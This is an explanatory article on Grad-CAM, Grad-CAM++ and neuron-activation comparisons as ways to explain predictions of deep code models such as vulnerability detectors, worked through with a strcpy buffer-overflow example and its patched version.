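# Grad-CAM saliency maps and neuron activation differences as explanations of deep code models

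## Code models, and what it means to explain one of their predictions

A deep code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Some are classifiers, which sort programs into classes such as "vulnerable" and "safe". Others are generative language models, which write code or text one piece at a time. These networks learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and nobody can tell why a network made a prediction by reading the millions of numbers inside it. Researchers therefore try to explain single predictions after the model has made them. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) scores the parts of a program by how much they appear to contribute to the prediction. Another method compares neuron activations to find units inside the network that respond differently to different programs. Researchers disagree about how well the results of either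 method show what a model relies on.

### One function, two versions

The C function below copies a name typed by a user into a buffer, which is a block of memory of fixed size.

```c
void save_name(char *input) {
    char buf[24];
    strcpy(buf, input);
}
```

The library function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that ends a C string, without checking whether the input fits in the buffer. A name of 24 characters or more therefore runs past the end of `buf`, and an attacker who controls the input may be able to crash the program or run their own code. The example function is based on an example in MITRE's *CWE-120*, the entry on "classic" buffer overflows in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. This old bug still ranks eleventh in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

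The patched version adds one line:

```c
void save_name(char *input) {
    char buf[24];
    if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(buf)) return;
    strcpy(buf, input);
}
```

Checking first that there is enough space is the remedy given in *strcpy.3*, the Linux man-pages project's manual page for the function. Both versions still call `strcpy` by design. A good classifier has to label the first version vulnerable and the second safe, whereas one that merely reacts to the word will label both vulnerable.

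### From text to class score

The model's software first cuts the function into tokens, the smallest pieces of code the model reads, such as `strcpy`, `(` or `buf`. Choices made at this stage limit what an explanation can truthfully report. Seas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, built a classifier for C with only 91 kinds of token. `strcpy` has its own token, but ordinary variable names all share one, and all numbers share another. `char buf[24]` and `char tmp[4096]` therefore become the same sequence. The network cannot use the size of the buffer, so any explanation based on that size can be rejected without a test. Russell, Kim and colleagues (2018), in an earlier paper with the same title, built a classifier that kept the digits, so that 24 became a 2 followed by a 4, because integers often matter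 to vulnerabilities.

Each token then becomes a vector, a short list of numbers. Seas and colleagues wrote the token's number as eight binary digits, while Russell and colleagues used thirteen values that the network adjusts during training. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. A neuron is one numbered unit in a layer, and its activation is its value for a given input, often a separate value at each token. The last layer produces a class score for every possible answer. If `save_name` gets 2.1 for "vulnerable" and 0.4 for "safe", a final step turns these scores into probabilities of about 85 and 15 per cent.

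What happens between the vectors and the scores depends on the type of network.

Convolutional networks slide small filters along the token sequence. At each step, a filter computes one number from a few neighbouring tokens, and the resulting row of numbers is a feature map. The filters of Seas and colleagues span five tokens, just enough for `strcpy(buf, input` without the closing bracket, and their network has 64 filters in its first layer and 128 in its second. Russell and colleagues used 512 filters, each nine tokens wide, and kept only the largest value that each filter produced anywhere in the function. The added check and the copy together take up 21 tokens in the patched version of `save_name`, so none of these nine-token filters covers both in full. The network can relate the two only by combining fragments whose positions it has discarded.

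Graph networks start from the structure of the program. In *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019), the nodes come from the function's syntax tree, and four kinds of edge join them: the tree's branches, the order in which statements can run, the flow of data through variables, and the order of the tokens. In the patched function, one edge leads from the `if` condition to `return` and another from the condition to `strcpy`, while data-flow edges connect the uses of `input`. Each node starts with a vector that represents its code and type. The network updates these vectors over several rounds, using each node's neighbours, and its final layers combine all the nodes into one prediction for the function. An activation therefore belongs to a node in the graph rather than a place in the text. *Devign* takes its vulnerable functions from four C projects, using the code as it stood before a security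 fix, and labelling them by hand took about 600 hours. The labels apply to whole functions and don't mark the faulty line, which is one reason to want a map of the parts that mattered.

Transformers, the type behind today's large language models, let every token exchange information with every other. In each layer, a mechanism called attention replaces the vector at each token with a weighted mixture drawn from the whole input, using weights that the layer computes from the vectors themselves. The first layer can therefore combine information from the check and the copy, however far apart they are. By the last layer, the vector at `strcpy` carries information from all over the function, so a high score at that position need not be due to the word `strcpy` itself. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a transformer with 125 million parameters, and *PTM4Tag+* (2024), a paper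 on tagging programmers' questions, lists it as having twelve layers. It was trained to fill in hidden tokens and spot replaced ones in functions from six programming languages. C was not among them, so a C vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT depends on further training with labelled examples. For classification, the network places a special marker in front of the input and uses the marker's final vector to represent the whole input.

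### What a gradient measures

Grad-CAM and some ways of ranking neurons depend on gradients. A gradient is how fast the class score changes when an internal value changes slightly. For example, if raising a neuron's activation from 0.50 to 0.51, with nothing else altered, raises a function's "vulnerable" score from 1.00 to 1.04, the gradient is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. A negative gradient means that raising the activation lowers the score. Software computes the gradients for all neurons in a single backward pass through the network, which takes little computation.

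Gradients are also local. They measure the effect of a small change, but people who look at a saliency map (a set of scores, one for each part of the input) usually want to know the effect of removal. Suppose that this neuron has no effect on the later layers below 0.25, so that the score is 4 × (*a* − 0.25) for an activation *a* above that value and zero otherwise. At 0.50 the gradient is 4, and a straight line drawn from there predicts that switching the neuron off will lower the score to −1.00, when the true result is 0.

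Gradients also require every step of the computation to respond smoothly enough to small changes. Transformers meet this condition because, as Feng and colleagues note, every component is differentiable. The system that Russell and colleagues found best on open-source code fails it because the network's activations are passed to a random forest, a vote among decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. A map made from the network alone would explain a different classifier from the one that made the prediction.

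### Three things an explanation may claim

Suppose an explanation of the first `save_name` highlights the `strcpy` line. The modest reading is that *this code affected the score*. One program is enough to test this, by replacing the line with something harmless, rerunning the model and checking whether the score falls. But the claim is weak, because code can affect the score for a bad reason as well as a good one. Russell and colleagues trained a simple baseline that counted tokens and ignored their order. They found that it relied on the length and complexity of the code, along with calls that programmers often misuse, such as `memcpy`. On open-source functions it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed bugs and false alarms, with 1 as the best) of 0.498, against 0.540 for their convolutional network used alone. Length did affect the baseline's predictions, but it is a spurious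 cue, meaning a pattern that goes with the label in the data without being the reason for it.

A stronger reading is that *the model represents this property*, for instance whether a program checks the length before copying. To establish this, researchers need to compare many programs, hold other differences constant, and find activations that reliably separate programs with the check from those without it. The patched `save_name` contains a length check, but it also contains an extra `if`, an extra `return` and fourteen more tokens. Without controls for these differences, a neuron that responds to any `if` could appear to detect length checks. Researchers also probe models for what they have learned. Feng and colleagues, for example, left CodeBERT's weights fixed and tested whether it could pick out a hidden token from among wrong candidates. Success on such a test shows that the model holds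 some information, but not whether the model uses it when predicting vulnerabilities.

The strongest reading is that the model reached its answer by a particular line of reasoning, in which it detected a copy into a fixed buffer, found no check, and therefore gave a high score. This claim requires evidence of both influence and representation. It also requires showing that changing the internal representation, while leaving the program unchanged, changes the verdict in the expected way, and that no simpler computation in the network explains the same results. Correct answers are weak evidence that the model reasoned this way. *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati, 2022) gives the example of a model that correctly describes a piece of Python as a bubble sort, but does so from the indentation or the brackets.

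The same doubt arises with real bugs. The classifier of Seas and colleagues correctly flagged a Linux kernel function that used `strncpy`, a relative of `strcpy` that takes a length limit. The programmer had set the limit to the length of the input instead of the size of the destination. The network may have learned to detect that mismatch, or it may react to copying functions of this family wherever they appear. The flag is consistent with both explanations. A lower score on the repaired version wouldn't show which is right, because the repair replaced the copying function as well as the limit.

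### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. A C programmer would find a highlight on `strcpy(buf, input)` plausible regardless of how the network made its prediction. A highlight on the closing brace would look absurd, but it could be faithful if the network relies on the function's length.

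Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the model when meaningful words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked.

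Jacovi and Goldberg also concede that nobody has a standard definition of a model's "reasoning process", or a rule for saying when two such processes are the same. Existing tests rely on working assumptions instead. Saliency maps rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and `save_name` gives a reason to doubt it. The danger there depends on how the copy, the buffer and the missing check relate to each other. How much the `strcpy` call should count depends on whether line three is there, so a model that handled the problem properly would be hard to describe with one independent score per token.

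They do not conclude that such maps are useless. Every explanation simplifies, so someone will always find an input on which it misleads, and they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They propose instead to grade how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A graded standard is more useful for code models, where a method might do well on short functions with one obvious fault and badly on long ones.

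### Generative models and closed models

A classifier has one score per class, which gives an explanation a clear target. A generative model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each step. As Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe, it adds to its output token by token until it produces one that signals the end. An explanation therefore usually addresses the score of a single next token. If such a model repairs `save_name`, a saliency map can show which parts of the input raised the score of `if` at the start of the new line. The other tokens in the patch have their own scores and maps, so no single map explains the whole patch. When a model writes an analysis before its verdict, the analysis becomes part of the input and also affects the verdict's score.

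Both methods need access to the model's internals. Grad-CAM uses activations and gradients, and computing gradients requires the weights, while comparing neurons requires at least the activations. Getting this access can take some work even with an open model. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues had to alter the implementation of CodeBERT to collect its attention weights, because the standard software did not return them by default. Outsiders cannot apply either method to a closed model that a company offers only as an online service. In the attack scenarios in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), an outside user can query such a service for its outputs, and sometimes for the probabilities of output tokens, but not for the model's internal representations. Outsiders can still delete the `strcpy` line, submit the function again and compare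 the outputs, but this tests only whether the line affected the output.

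## How Grad-CAM scores the parts of a program

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks with one particular architecture. On those networks, a CAM map divides the class score among the input positions. Grad-CAM uses gradients to produce a similar map for networks that CAM cannot handle, though on most of them the map is an approximation.

### Class activation mapping

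Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for image classifiers. It needs a convolutional network with a very simple ending. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, the network averages each map over all its positions, and a linear output layer multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $A_{k,i}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $i$, $n$ is the number of positions and $w_k$ is the weight for feature map $k$, the class score is

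$$y = \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i A_{k,i} \right)$$

These are only sums and products, so changing their order leaves the result the same:

$$y = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left( \sum_k w_k A_{k,i} \right)$$

The inner sum gives each position's CAM score, and the average of these scores is exactly $y$ when the output layer has no bias. Most output layers do add a bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the input, but Zhou and colleagues fixed it at zero because it had little effect on accuracy. They also write the average as a plain sum, which moves the factor $1/n$ into the weights, so the scores in their map add up to the class score instead of averaging to it.

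The CAM scores account exactly for the last step of the computation, but not for the earlier steps. A high score at `strcpy` means that the feature maps had values there that raised the class score. It doesn't show which tokens produced those values, because each filter covers several tokens.

Few networks end with the averaging step and linear output that CAM requires. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of three well-known image classifiers with these and retrain the networks. VGGnet's error rate rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent, and AlexNet's rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, which they reduced by adding two more layers. Code models have the same problem. The convolutional network of Russell and colleagues keeps the largest value in each feature map, not the average. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes graph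 classifiers that combine their nodes by mean, maximum or sum and then pass the result through another small network. An analyst who rebuilt such a detector to suit CAM would get a map of the rebuilt detector, not of the one that made the prediction.

### Gradients in place of weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the rebuilding by estimating the weights from gradients. The analyst first picks a class and takes its score $y$, before the step that turns scores into probabilities. The analyst also picks a layer, normally the last convolutional one. A backward pass then gives the gradient of $y$ with respect to every activation in that layer, and averaging the gradients over the positions of a feature map gives the map's weight:

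$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{k,i}}$$

The last step multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the weighted maps position by position, and replaces any negative total with zero:

$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,i}\right)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The totals before ReLU is applied make up the raw map, and the scores $s_i$ make up the final map. Many networks also apply ReLU to their activations.

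On a network built for CAM, the two methods agree up to a constant factor. Raising one activation $A_{k,i}$ by a small amount $d$ raises the average of feature map $k$ by $d/n$ and $y$ by $w_k d/n$. The gradient is therefore $w_k/n$ at every position, and so is its average $\alpha_k$. This makes the raw Grad-CAM map equal to the CAM map divided by $n$. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this in an appendix and point out that the constant disappears when software rescales the map for display.

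On other networks, Grad-CAM approximates everything after the chosen layer as a weighted sum of the activations, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a "partial linearization" of the network. When the later layers compute something more complicated, the raw map may not add up to the class score. For example, the neuron used earlier to explain gradients had an activation of 0.50 and a gradient of 4, so gradient times activation gives 2.00, but the actual score was 1.00.

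The other approximation is averaging the gradients, which can cause errors when the gradient differs between positions. If the network sums or averages the positions immediately after the chosen layer, every position has the same gradient, however complicated the later layers are, so averaging the gradients causes no error.

Computing a Grad-CAM map takes only one run of the model and part of a backward pass, whereas deleting each token of a 200-token function in turn takes 200 extra runs.

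Discarding the negative totals made a large difference in the original tests. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that positions with negative totals in a photograph probably belong to other objects. They counted an error when a box drawn around the brightest region missed the object or the network misnamed it. The error rate rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent when they kept the negative totals. It changed much less when they used the absolute value of each gradient (58.19 per cent) or the largest gradient instead of the average (59.96 per cent). A map can score well on this test by locating the whole object, even if the network relied on only part of it.

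The argument about other objects doesn't apply well to a detector with only two classes, because evidence against "vulnerable" is likely to be evidence for "safe". If a network had learned that a length check makes a copy harmless, the check would get a negative total on the "vulnerable" map, and the final map would show nothing there. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a remedy called a counterfactual explanation, which reverses the sign of the gradients before averaging, so the map shows exactly the positions that the ordinary one discards.

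### An example with four positions

Suppose that a small classifier processes the call `strcpy(buf, input);` and, for simplicity, that it has only four positions: `strcpy`, `buf`, `input` and the semicolon. Its last layer has two feature maps. The network averages each one and multiplies the averages by 0.8 and −0.4 to get the score for "vulnerable". The averages are 6/4 = 1.5 and 3/4 = 0.75, so

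$$y = 0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.9$$

Each gradient is the output weight divided by four, which gives Grad-CAM weights of 0.2 and −0.1.

| | `strcpy` | `buf` | `input` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Map 1 × 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Map 2 × −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Raw map | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Final map | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

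The raw map adds up to 0.9, the class score. The final map adds up to 1.0 because the last step removed the semicolon's −0.1. Reading the final scores as shares of the prediction is therefore slightly wrong, even for this network, where the raw map is exact.

`buf` gets a zero because both feature maps are active there and cancel, with one adding 0.2 to the score and the other subtracting 0.2. A token that the network ignored completely would also get zero, so the score is easy to misread. The counterfactual map is (0, 0, 0, 0.1), which gives the semicolon a positive score but leaves `buf` at zero.

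Software usually rescales the map before showing it. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a shorter paper also called *Grad-CAM*, describe this step as part of producing the heat map. Subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the range turns (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0) into (1, 0, 0.67, 0). The brightest token always gets a 1, so a map whose largest score was 0.006 can look as vivid as one whose largest was 0.6. Readers can therefore reasonably compare colours within a function, but not between functions.

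### What Grad-CAM++ changes

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* to fix a weakness of Grad-CAM on images that contain several objects of the same class. In their example, three feature maps of 80 positions each respond to different parts of the picture, covering 15, 4 and 2 positions. If the gradient is 1 wherever a map responds and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest pattern almost disappears from the result, although its gradient is just as high where it occurs. Something similar could happen in a function with two faults, if one covered fifteen tokens and the other two.

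Grad-CAM++ gives every position its own coefficient $\beta_{k,i}$ and ignores negative gradients:

$$w_k = \sum_i \beta_{k,i} \max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{k,i}}\right)$$

In the imagined picture, coefficients of 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 at the responding positions give all three feature maps a weight of 1. In general the coefficients depend on second and third derivatives, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the class score by its exponential, $Y = e^y$, which has derivatives of every order. If the layers after the chosen one contain only linear steps and ReLUs, the coefficient simplifies to

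$$\beta_{k,i} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{k,i} \sum_j A_{k,j}}$$

where $g_{k,i}$ is the ordinary gradient of $y$ at that position and is not zero.

In the four-position example, the gradient for feature map 1 is 0.2 everywhere and its activations add up to 6, so every coefficient is 1/3.2, or 0.3125. The weight is 4 × 0.3125 × 0.2 × $e^{0.9}$, about 0.61. Feature map 2 has only negative gradients, so its weight is zero. The result is roughly (1.84, 0.61, 1.23, 0), which rescales to (1, 0.33, 0.67, 0). Grad-CAM gave `buf` a score of zero because feature map 2 cancelled the 0.2 from feature map 1. Grad-CAM++ removes that cancellation, so `buf` gets a third of the score of `strcpy`.

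Grad-CAM++ therefore differs from CAM even on a network where CAM's breakdown of the class score is exact, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues call it only "loosely" a generalisation of Grad-CAM. The difference matters for vulnerability detectors. In Grad-CAM, a feature map that lowers the "vulnerable" score can dim the tokens where it is active, but Grad-CAM++ drops that feature map if its gradients are all negative.

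### Token sequences, pictures and graphs

The formulas apply unchanged to a convolutional network that takes tokens in order. The positions run along the code, and the average covers all of them. But a position in the chosen layer rarely corresponds to a single token. In a network with two layers of filters, each five positions wide, and no downsampling between them, each value in the second layer depends on nine tokens. A peak centred on the bracket after `strcpy` could therefore be due to the function name, the buffer or something on the line before.

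Some detectors, such as VulCNN, first turn the program into a picture. VulCNN comes with Grad-CAM++ as its explanation method, according to Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond Fidelity*. Here the average runs over rows and columns, as it does for photographs, and the analyst must work out which code each cell of the map covers. If the picture shows a 70-line function from top to bottom and the map has 14 rows, each row covers five lines. In the original Grad-CAM experiments, Selvaraju and colleagues found that bicycles dropped out of some results, and they suggest that a 14 × 14 map has too few cells to pick up such thin shapes. A fault confined to one line of code could be lost in the same way.

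Graph networks have nodes where the other types have positions. In 2019 Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted CAM and Grad-CAM to them and tried the results on molecules and on graphs of the objects in photographs. Each node has a vector of numbers, and the $k$-th number of every vector, taken across the whole graph, plays the part of feature map $k$. The analyst averages the gradient over all $N$ nodes to get one weight per number, and then scores each node by the weighted sum of its own vector. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, write this in one line, with $e_m$ for the final vector of node $m$ and $\nabla_{e_m} y$ for the list of gradients at that node:

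$$\text{score of node } m = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_{e_j} y \right)^{\!\top} e_m$$

Pope and colleagues then set negative scores to zero, as in the image version. Their network averages over the nodes and feeds the result to a linear classifier, so the Grad-CAM map at its last layer matches the CAM map.

After three rounds of updates, a node's vector can contain information from nodes three edges away. A high score on the `strcpy` node of `save_name` may therefore come partly from the declaration of `buf`. Pope and colleagues also propose a variant that averages maps from every layer, which gives some influence to the early layers, where each vector still mostly describes its own node. The maps can be averaged directly because each has one score per node, even though the vectors in their network grow from 128 to 512 numbers.

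Cheng and colleagues applied the graph version of Grad-CAM to four vulnerability detectors, including *Devign*, using the gradients at the final node vectors. Two of the others, Reveal and IVDetect, add up their node vectors to represent the whole function, so every node has the same gradient and averaging the gradients loses no information. *Devign* instead passes the node vectors through a convolutional layer, so its gradients can differ between nodes, and averaging can hide those differences.

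Grad-CAM scores nodes but not edges. In the patched `save_name`, the edge from the length check to `strcpy` represents that the copy runs only if the check passes. The map can highlight the check, the copy, or both, but it has no separate score for the edge. Other methods that Cheng and colleagues tested, such as GNNExplainer, do score edges.

### Transformers

A transformer has no feature maps in the original sense, so the analyst has to choose a substitute. One common choice is the hidden states, the vectors that a layer produces for the tokens. If each vector contains $D$ numbers, the $d$-th number followed from token to token is treated as feature map $d$. With $h_{i,d}$ for that number at token $i$, the formulas become

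$$\alpha_d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{i,d}}, \qquad s_i = \max\left(0,\ \sum_d \alpha_d h_{i,d}\right)$$

The average now runs over tokens. The algebra is the same as before, but the scores are harder to interpret because hidden states can be negative. Selvaraju and colleagues used feature maps after a ReLU, where zero means that a filter's pattern is absent. With hidden states, a weight of −0.1 and a token value of −4 give a product of +0.4, so a token can be highlighted because it has very little of a feature that would have lowered the model's output score.

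A more serious difficulty is that a CodeBERT-style detector classifies using only the final vector of the marker in front of the input. At the output of the last layer, changing the vector at `strcpy` has no effect on the class score, and all the gradients are zero except those at the marker. If the analyst averages gradients over the code tokens alone, the map is blank. Using the marker's gradients as weights instead produces a map of which tokens have final vectors similar to those that raise the class score at the marker, even though the code tokens' final vectors don't affect the prediction. Measuring just before the last attention step avoids this, because that step still passes information from the other tokens to the marker. Generative models have the same problem, since they predict the next token from the vector at the last position.

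Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined how researchers handle these choices in transformers that classify images. They list six places within a layer where an analyst can take the values, from the normalised input of the attention step to the output of the whole layer. At each place, the analyst can either average the gradients over the image tokens or use only those at the marker. A twelve-layer model therefore has 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 possible maps for a single prediction. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and others looked almost like a negative of the expected map. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer, but a convincing map may still be unfaithful.

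A review of 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their version or clearly cited earlier work that had adapted the method to transformers. These papers are about images, but CodeBERT also has twelve layers and a marker token, so a paper that reports only "Grad-CAM on CodeBERT" would leave just as many versions of the method possible. Code models do avoid one step, because their tokens are already in reading order and don't need to be rearranged into a grid.

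Attention weights can also substitute for the feature maps. Each transformer layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. For a classifier, the relevant weights are those that determine how much the marker's vector takes from each token. Within each head, the analyst averages the gradient of the class score with respect to these weights, multiplies the weights by that average, and then adds the results across heads.

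Suppose one head gives `strcpy`, `buf`, `input` and the semicolon attention weights of (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), another gives them (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4), and the heads' averaged gradients are 0.5 and −0.3. The weighted sum is (0.27, −0.07, 0.07, −0.07), and setting the negative values to zero gives the final map, (0.27, 0, 0.07, 0). Averaging the attention without gradients would have given (0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.25), which ranks `input` last. The gradients also make the map specific to the class the analyst asked about, whereas plain attention is the same for every class.

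Wall and colleagues note that one can also discard negative values within each head before adding the heads. In this example, the result would be (0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05), and `buf` and the semicolon would reappear on the map.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 that apply Grad-CAM to code transformers are hard to find, so there is no common practice to compare with these options. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) explains transformer-based detectors with other methods: raw attention; layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed; and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input moves in small steps from a neutral reference to the real code. The last two can score the input tokens directly, so the analyst does not have to choose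 an internal layer, though integrated gradients does require choosing a reference.

### Choosing the layer, the score and the scale

For convolutional networks, the last convolutional layer is a reasonable default. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend it because it combines the most abstract features with some remaining information about position. On two image classifiers, their maps located the object less and less well at earlier layers. The argument for the last layer depends on each position keeping its own content through the network. It is weaker for transformers, where every attention step mixes the tokens, and the terrier maps suggest that the default may be a poor one there.

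The choice of score also affects what the map explains. A token that raises the "vulnerable" and "safe" scores by the same amount looks important on the "vulnerable" map but does not affect the verdict, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. An analyst who wants to explain the verdict can use that difference as the target. Using *p*, the probability of "vulnerable", instead multiplies every gradient of the difference by *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.13 when *p* is 85 per cent and 0.001 when it is 99.9 per cent. The relative values in the map stay the same, but all of them shrink as the model's confidence increases. Rescaling the map for display hides this change.

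Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class, even one the model did not predict. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a classifier labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust. It also means that an analyst can get a clear "vulnerable" map for a function that the detector classifies as safe with high confidence, so a map should always come with the prediction.

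With a generative model, the target can also be longer than a single token. Selvaraju and colleagues used the log probability of an entire caption to explain a model that describes photographs. Doing the same for a generated patch to `save_name` would produce a single map that combines the reasons for `if`, `strlen` and every other token in the new line.

If the chosen layer has fewer positions than the input, the map has to be stretched to the input's length. For images, Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with smoothly changing values. Suppose a network reduces four tokens to two positions, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Copying each score to both of its tokens gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), while linear interpolation gives (0.8, 0.65, 0.35, 0.2). Neither method shows which token in each pair was responsible for the score. Smoothing makes some sense in a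 photograph, where neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. In code, the token next to an important one may belong to a different statement, but interpolation still gives it part of the score.

### From tokens to lines

Programmers fix code line by line, so analysts often combine token scores into line scores. The method they use can change which line ranks highest, even with the same model and saliency map. Suppose one line has six tokens that score 0.2 each and another has two tokens that score 0.5 each. The longer line ranks first if the scores are summed (1.2 against 1.0), but the shorter line ranks first if they are averaged (0.5 against 0.2) or if each line is given its highest token score.

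Summing token scores favours long lines. In the patched `save_name`, the length check has fourteen tokens and the `strcpy` line has seven, so if every token scored 0.1, the check would get 1.4 and the copy 0.7. Many transformers also split long names into several tokens, so the length of a variable's name can affect the rank of its line. Averaging the scores instead favours short lines, since a closing brace on its own line can outrank every other line if that one token scores high.

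A line's score also depends on whether negative scores are discarded before or after the scores are added up. The four positions in the worked example all belong to one line. Discarding negatives first gives that line 1.0, whereas adding first gives it 0.9. The gap can be much larger on a line where strong positive and negative scores cancel when added.

Graph detectors need a similar conversion. Cheng and colleagues took the one, three, five or seven highest-scoring nodes and compared them with the lines labelled as faulty. The same number of nodes can cover different amounts of code. If each node stands for a statement, five nodes cover five statements, but *Devign* also has nodes for the pieces of each statement in the syntax tree, so its five highest-scoring nodes could all come from `strcpy(buf, input)`.

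## How neuron activations are compared

Whereas Grad-CAM scores parts of a program, comparing activations scores parts of the network by finding neurons whose values change when the program changes or when further training changes the model. The arithmetic is mostly subtraction, but choosing what to compare is hard because almost any two programs produce thousands of differences, many of them unrelated to the defect.

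### Two programs, two groups or two versions of the model

Write $a_n(x)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ on program $x$. The simplest comparison runs one model on two programs, such as the two versions of `save_name`, and subtracts:

$$\Delta_n = a_n(x_1) - a_n(x_2)$$

Activation differences show which neurons respond to an edit, but not which part of the edit they respond to. A difference of zero for every neuron is easier to interpret. For example, the classifier of Seas and colleagues cannot distinguish `char buf[24]` from `char buf[4096]`, so changing the buffer size changes no neuron's activation.

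Comparing two groups means running one model on many vulnerable and many safe programs and subtracting the averages. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, did this with Gemma-2-2b, a language model with two billion parameters, on 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions. With $V$ for the vulnerable group and $S$ for the safe one, the mean difference is

$$M_n = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} a_n(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} a_n(x)$$

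Averaging reduces the influence of any single function's peculiarities. The result describes only a tendency, so a neuron with a large $M_n$ may be inactive on `save_name`. Any other difference between the groups, such as length, also affects the average.

The remaining option is to give the same program to two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) defines the difference at layer $\ell$ and token position $j$ as

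$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}$$

where $h$ is the token's vector at the output of the layer. The input is identical, so the tokens line up and length cannot explain the difference. This comparison can answer what the training changed, but the change may have little to do with the program. The experiments in that paper averaged the differences at the first five tokens over 10,000 samples of ordinary text. The averages revealed what each model had learned during fine-tuning, such as false facts about baking cakes, even though the text was unrelated. The paper attributes this constant shift to overfitting, and mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed it.

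A detector made by fine-tuning CodeBERT could have a similar shift on every function, vulnerable or not. An analyst can cancel it by comparing two programs in both versions of the model:

$$\left[a_n^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_1) - a_n^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_2)\right] - \left[a_n^{\text{base}}(x_1) - a_n^{\text{base}}(x_2)\right]$$

If fine-tuning raises a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 0.8 on the vulnerable function and from 0.1 to 0.7 on the patched one, the result is zero. Both activations rose by 0.6, so the patch still lowers the activation by 0.1, as it did before fine-tuning.

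### Neuron 17 in another network

Subtracting one activation from another only makes sense if both belong to the same neuron, as when one model runs twice. Two networks that started from different random weights do not share neurons, even if they have the same architecture and learned from the same data.

If neurons 17 and 40 in a layer swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same for every input, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the number of equivalent orderings as about 10<sup>3498</sup> for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons. Only the random seed determines which ordering training produces. Neuron 17 might respond to copying functions in one detector and to closing braces in another, in which case the difference between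 their activations would mean nothing.

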